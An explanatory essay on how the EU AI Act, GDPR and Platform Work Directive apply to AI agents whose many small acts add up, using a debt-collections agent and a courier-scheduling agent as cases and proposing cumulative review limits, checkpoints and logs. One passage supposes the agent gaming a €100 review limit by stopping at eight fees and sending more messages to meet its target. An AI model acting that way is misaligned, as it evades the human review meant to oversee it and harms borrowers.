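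Adding a human reviewer does not change that purpose. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider can't avoid the high-risk category just by requiring human involvement. A recruitment tool that ranks candidates remains high-risk even if a recruiter approves every ranking. Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, does not apply to a decision if a recruiter really considers each candidate.

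Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, override the system's output and stop it. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, to monitor the system, and to keep its logs for at least six months. If deployers use an Annex III system to make or help make decisions about people, they must also inform those people.

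Neither article generally requires a person to take part in each decision. A delivery company might comply by having one supervisor watch a dashboard for 500 couriers, provided she can recognise problems and intervene. But she won't notice that a courier is losing an hour a week if the dashboard shows only today's shifts.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products.

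A system already in use on the relevant date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, although public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 in any case. A company that introduces an agent in 2027 could therefore keep it outside these rules for years. It is unclear whether replacing the agent's language model would count as a significant change. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts over time in ways nobody can trace.

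### An agent made of small tasks

Article 6(3) exempts an Annex III system that poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome of decisions. As set out in the European Commission's *Article 6*, the system must be intended to do at least one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of a human activity that is already complete;
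- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- perform a preparatory task for an assessment.

Providers judge for themselves whether they qualify. They must document their reasoning and register the system in an EU database, though the 2026 changes reduced the information they have to submit.

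The provider of a recruitment agent might argue that the agent only performs narrow procedural tasks. One component converts CVs into text, another removes duplicates, a third looks up the job requirements, and a fourth ranks the applicants. The first two closely resemble the AI Act's examples of narrow procedural tasks. Ranking applicants does not, but the provider could try to register the other three components as exempt.

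The European Commission's draft rejects this approach. If several AI systems together materially influence a decision about someone, the Commission treats them as one system, so that providers can't avoid the rules by splitting up their software. It applies the same principle to agents whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. The law firm Freshfields notes a limited exception for procedural or preparatory components that are genuinely separable and don't contribute to that purpose. A tool that books rooms for interviews would probably qualify.

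Another sentence in the draft seems to deny the exemption to any component of an agentic system, which would include the room-booking tool. The narrower version makes more sense, because booking a room doesn't affect who gets the job.

The draft is unusually clear that small steps can count together. But it combines the parts of a system that influence a decision, while the borrower is complaining that many decisions add up over six months. Combining the agent's components does not settle whether her 15 late fees count as one decision.

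The profiling rule is a further obstacle for providers. An Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it performs only a narrow procedural task. According to the draft, sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, but an agent that adapts its behaviour to each person will often be profiling them. Postponing a call because the agent predicts that the borrower will pay anyway is profiling, however minor the postponement, while postponing it because all the staff are busy is not.

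Small tasks therefore do little to help a provider whose agent is on the Annex III list and profiles people. But profiling alone doesn't put a system on the list.

### Whether the collections agent is high-risk

Annex III covers AI systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, which the draft defines as their ability and willingness to pay what they owe under a contract. When the collections agent marks a borrower "unlikely to cooperate", it seems to be assessing their willingness to pay, and an agent that picks a payment plan may have to judge what the borrower can afford.

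On the other hand, Annex III includes creditworthiness assessments because they often determine whether people can get essential services, and the borrower already has her loan. The draft excludes systems that only set prices, handle complaints about loan decisions, or monitor existing loans for the lender's internal risk management. Its examples don't mention debt collection.

The payment plan is the strongest reason to treat the agent as high-risk. Giving someone longer to pay resembles giving her new credit, and the draft's high-risk category includes systems that assess creditworthiness and set the price of credit in one process. The agent doesn't assess creditworthiness when it charges a €12 fee on a fixed date. Even if the plan makes the agent high-risk, the lender could argue that its duties don't extend to the fees, because under the draft a credit-scoring system with several purposes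 has to meet the requirements only for its high-risk purpose.

Under the general part of the European Commission's draft, an agent also counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything, unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses, and a sentence in the terms of service is not enough to exclude them. If the provider excludes credit assessment and the lender uses the agent for it anyway, the lender may take on the provider's duties.

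The food delivery courier is in a stronger position than the borrower. Annex III covers systems that allocate tasks based on workers' behaviour or personal traits, which includes an agent that reduces her shifts because it rates her as unreliable. The agent also profiles her, so its provider can't use the exemption.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a software vendor's guide, the draft treats a system as high-risk when its classification is in real doubt. That would count against the provider of a collections agent. There is still little official guidance on agents. Nannini and colleagues found that the EU's AI Office had published none specifically about them by early 2026. The July regulation lists "Agentic AI" among the codes for the bodies that certify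 AI systems but does not define it.

### The right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU AI Act entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, according to Mishcon de Reya's copy of the provision, *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on output from most Annex III systems. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it applies even when a person has carefully considered the case.

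However, the decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect, and the person affected must consider it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. A courier who loses one hour a week therefore faces the same difficulty as under Article 22. The Act requires supervision of the whole system that allocates her shifts, but it entitles her only to an explanation of a significant decision, not to have a person reconsider it.

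The right's starting date is also uncertain. The European Commission's *Article 86* places the right in a chapter that the July regulation did not postpone, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so a company can argue that no Annex III system is legally high-risk before then and nobody can use the right yet.

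### Evaluations, impact assessments and fairness

The Platform Work Directive comes closer to requiring a review of how small decisions add up. Under Article 10, a platform must evaluate how the individual decisions of its automated systems, significant or not, affect workers, including their working conditions. It must do this at least every two years and involve workers' representatives. If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination, or finds that decisions infringed workers' rights, the platform must take steps to prevent such decisions, which can mean changing the system or no longer using it.

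A courier who loses 75% of her earnings in 20 weeks could wait up to two years for an evaluation, and the evaluation could miss her losses. If the agent moves hours from 100 couriers to 100 others, the average stays the same, so a report that contains only averages would show no effect. If the company compared each courier's first and latest months, it would see that 100 people had lost a large share of their hours.

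The GDPR requires an impact assessment before an organisation starts processing that is likely to create a high risk for people. One of the examples in Article 35 is a systematic and extensive evaluation of people, based on automated processing, that leads to significant decisions. The evaluation doesn't have to be based "solely" on automated processing, so adding a human reviewer doesn't remove the duty to carry out an assessment.

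The assessment is a good place to calculate the worst case. A lender might describe its agent's charges as "small late fees of €12". At the rate in the collections case, a borrower would pay 30 of them in a year, or €360. The assessment should include that figure. But the lender writes the assessment, usually doesn't have to publish it, and doesn't have to give the borrower a copy.

From December 2027, a lender that uses a high-risk system to evaluate creditworthiness must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights. This assessment must cover how long and how often the lender intends to use the system, and which groups it may harm. The European Parliament and Council now allow deployers to reuse parts of their GDPR assessment. If the lender's GDPR assessment ignored the total cost of the fees, the lender may copy that omission into the new assessment.

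The GDPR's fairness principle applies to all processing of personal data, however minor its effects. A regulator could find it unfair to keep charging a borrower for late payment while postponing the call in which she could have changed her payment date. It wouldn't have to determine whether any of these acts counted as a decision. The principle can cover the whole six months, but it doesn't specify how many postponed calls are too many, and it doesn't give the borrower a right to human review.

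### A €100 limit per borrower

None of these rules specifies when an employee must look at a particular borrower's account. The lender could specify this with a cumulative limit, keeping a running total for each borrower and passing the account to an employee when the total exceeds a set amount. The AEPD includes "circuit breakers and hard step limits" among its measures for controlling agents. A simple step limit counts every act equally, so a limit of 30 steps would stop the collections agent after about three months, mostly because of the messages it sends. A limit in euros would track the borrower's losses more closely.

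Suppose the limit is €100 and counts only late fees, which are €12 each. Eight fees total €96, and the ninth brings the total to €108 and triggers a review. If the employee then moves the borrower's payment date to the day after payday, the borrower can avoid the last six fees, worth €72. It would be better for the agent to ask before charging any fee that would take the total over the limit. An employee would then decide on the ninth fee before it took effect, and the borrower could avoid seven fees, worth €84.

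The result depends on what the lender counts. The table assumes that the agent spreads the 15 fees evenly over six months, that the payment plan starts at the beginning of the third month, and that the plan's extra cost of €20 is due at the end of each month.

| What the €100 limit counts | When the total exceeds €100 | Late fees charged by then |
|---|---|---:|
| All late fees | Ninth fee, in month four | €108 |
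| All late fees, plus the plan's extra cost as she pays it | End of month three | €84 |
| All late fees, plus the plan's full extra cost of €240 when it starts | Start of month three | €60 |
| All late fees, minus a €50 charge that the agent waived in month three | Thirteenth fee, in month six | €156 |
| Late fees within one month | Never | €180 |
| Late fees within any three months | Never | €180 |

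A lender that totals fees over one or three months could thus advertise a €100 limit that never triggers a review of this account, because its agent charges at most three fees in a month (€36) and eight in three months (€96). The total should therefore run for as long as the lender is collecting the same arrears, although people can dispute which fees belong to one series.

The total should also include the full extra cost of the plan, and the lender should check the total before the borrower accepts. An employee could then save her €240 by offering her the cheaper plan, and could also prevent later fees. Ordinary software should calculate the extra cost by comparing the plan with the cheapest one available, because an agent that had overlooked the cheaper plan would record an extra cost of zero.

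None of these totals includes the postponed calls, which cost nothing directly. The lender could set a separate limit that triggers a review at the third postponed call. The review would come after about two months, when the borrower had paid about five fees, and could save her the other ten fees, a total of €120.

An agent might also work around the limit. If it has a target for reducing arrears and reviews slow it down, it might stop at eight fees and then send more messages, which the limit doesn't count. The lender could check whether unusually many accounts stop just below €100.

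Reviewing only the accounts that exceed a limit takes much less work than reviewing every act. If one in ten of the lender's 10,000 accounts exceeds the limit, and an employee spends 20 minutes on each of those, the reviews take about 333 hours. Spending two minutes on every act would take 20,000 hours. Employees would still need to read the whole account, because the ninth fee may be correct on its own.

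No law discussed here requires such a limit. UK ministers could probably introduce something similar under Article 22D by specifying that a charge has a significant effect if it takes a customer's total above a certain amount. In the EU, a lender could adopt a limit to reduce the risks it identifies in its impact assessment.

### Stops before irreversible acts

Some acts need a person's approval even if they happen only once. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) distinguishes acts that an organisation can easily undo, such as creating a draft or a pending record, from acts that are hard to undo, such as making a payment or updating an official record. It also distinguishes a checkpoint, where the agent always stops at a set step, from escalation, where the agent decides whether to ask for help. A checkpoint is safer before an act that is hard to undo because it doesn't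 depend on the agent recognising a problem.

The collections agent should therefore always stop before it reports a default to a credit agency, since other lenders may act on the report before anyone corrects it. It should also stop before it commits the borrower to a payment plan.

It is harder to say whether a late fee is reversible. The lender can refund €12 in seconds, but if the fee caused the borrower's rent payment to fail, a refund a month later doesn't undo the consequences. The lender should consider how hard it would be for the borrower to put things right, as well as for itself. Similarly, the lender can easily reschedule a postponed call, but the borrower can't recover a deadline she missed while waiting.

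The lender could make late fees easier to reverse by recording them as pending and not collecting them until the end of the month. An employee would then see two or three fees together and could cancel them before the borrower paid anything. If the employee properly considered the borrower's circumstances, this could count as meaningful human involvement. But if the lender treats the fees as reversible and collects them immediately, checkpoints will not stop them from adding up.

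### Logs and a right to contest a series

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. A basic log of the collections agent's work would list 15 fees and nine postponed calls but might not show how these affected the borrower. A more useful log would link each act to the agent's reason, the running total for that borrower, and later outcomes such as a default or a request for hardship relief.

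The lender might then find that 12% of borrowers with at least five postponed calls eventually default, compared with 4% of those with none. This wouldn't prove that postponing calls causes defaults, because the agent may postpone calls to people who were already less likely to pay. To find out, the lender could choose some borrowers at random and guarantee them a prompt call.

The six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short for this case. The payment plan lasts 12 months, so a lender that deleted its logs after six could lose the record of why the agent chose the plan while the borrower was still making payments.

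The borrower also needs a way to use these records. A right to contest a series of decisions would let her make one objection to how the lender had treated her account since a certain date. An employee would have to examine the whole history and could refund earlier fees, change the plan and give the agent new instructions. She wouldn't have to make 15 separate complaints or persuade a court that the fees together were one decision.

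Such a right would need a threshold, since otherwise a customer could demand a review of six months of records over a €5 charge. The €100 limit could also be used for this. When the total exceeded it, the lender would notify the borrower, while there was still time to change the pattern, that she had paid €108 in late fees, that the agent had postponed five calls, and that she could ask for a review.

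### Whether the borrower gets her money back

A lender could meet all its duties under the AI Act and still leave the borrower €420 worse off. Suppose the lender finds through monitoring that the agent postpones too many calls, and corrects it for all future customers. This borrower gets nothing, and any fine the lender pays doesn't go to her. The Act gives her no right to a human review of her account, and she can demand an explanation only of a significant decision.

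The European consumer organisation BEUC has criticised the lack of information about such decisions. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that people can't challenge unfair or mistaken decisions without knowing the reasons, and that explanations under Article 86 must enable them to make that challenge. Better explanations would help with the payment plan, but not with fees that are too small for Article 86 to cover.

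One argument for supervising whole systems is that individual rights often fail people who don't know anything is wrong. If the agent treats 1,000 borrowers this way and 2% of them complain, only 20 have any chance of a refund. A good audit could find all 1,000, but this helps them only if the lender has to repay them. The law could require a lender that discovers such a fault to identify everyone affected and refund their losses. At €420 each, that would cost the lender €420,000, which would give it a reason to find the fault early.

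Existing law connects the two levels to some extent. Under the amended AI Act, public bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain a company's documents through the authority that supervises AI systems. An equality body could use them to investigate whether the agent treats some groups worse than others. The borrower has no such access, though she can request her own data under the GDPR.

She may also be able to claim compensation under Article 82 of the GDPR, which covers damage from any breach of the regulation, including its fairness principle. She wouldn't have to show that a fee was a significant decision. But she would have to prove that the lender broke the law and caused her loss by doing so, which is a lot of work for €420. A collective action like the one against Uber could spread the cost over many claimants.

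Compensation also comes late. If the fees cause the borrower to miss a rent payment and lose her home, a refund two years later won't get it back. A right to contest the series would let her object in the fourth month, before the agent charged the last six fees.
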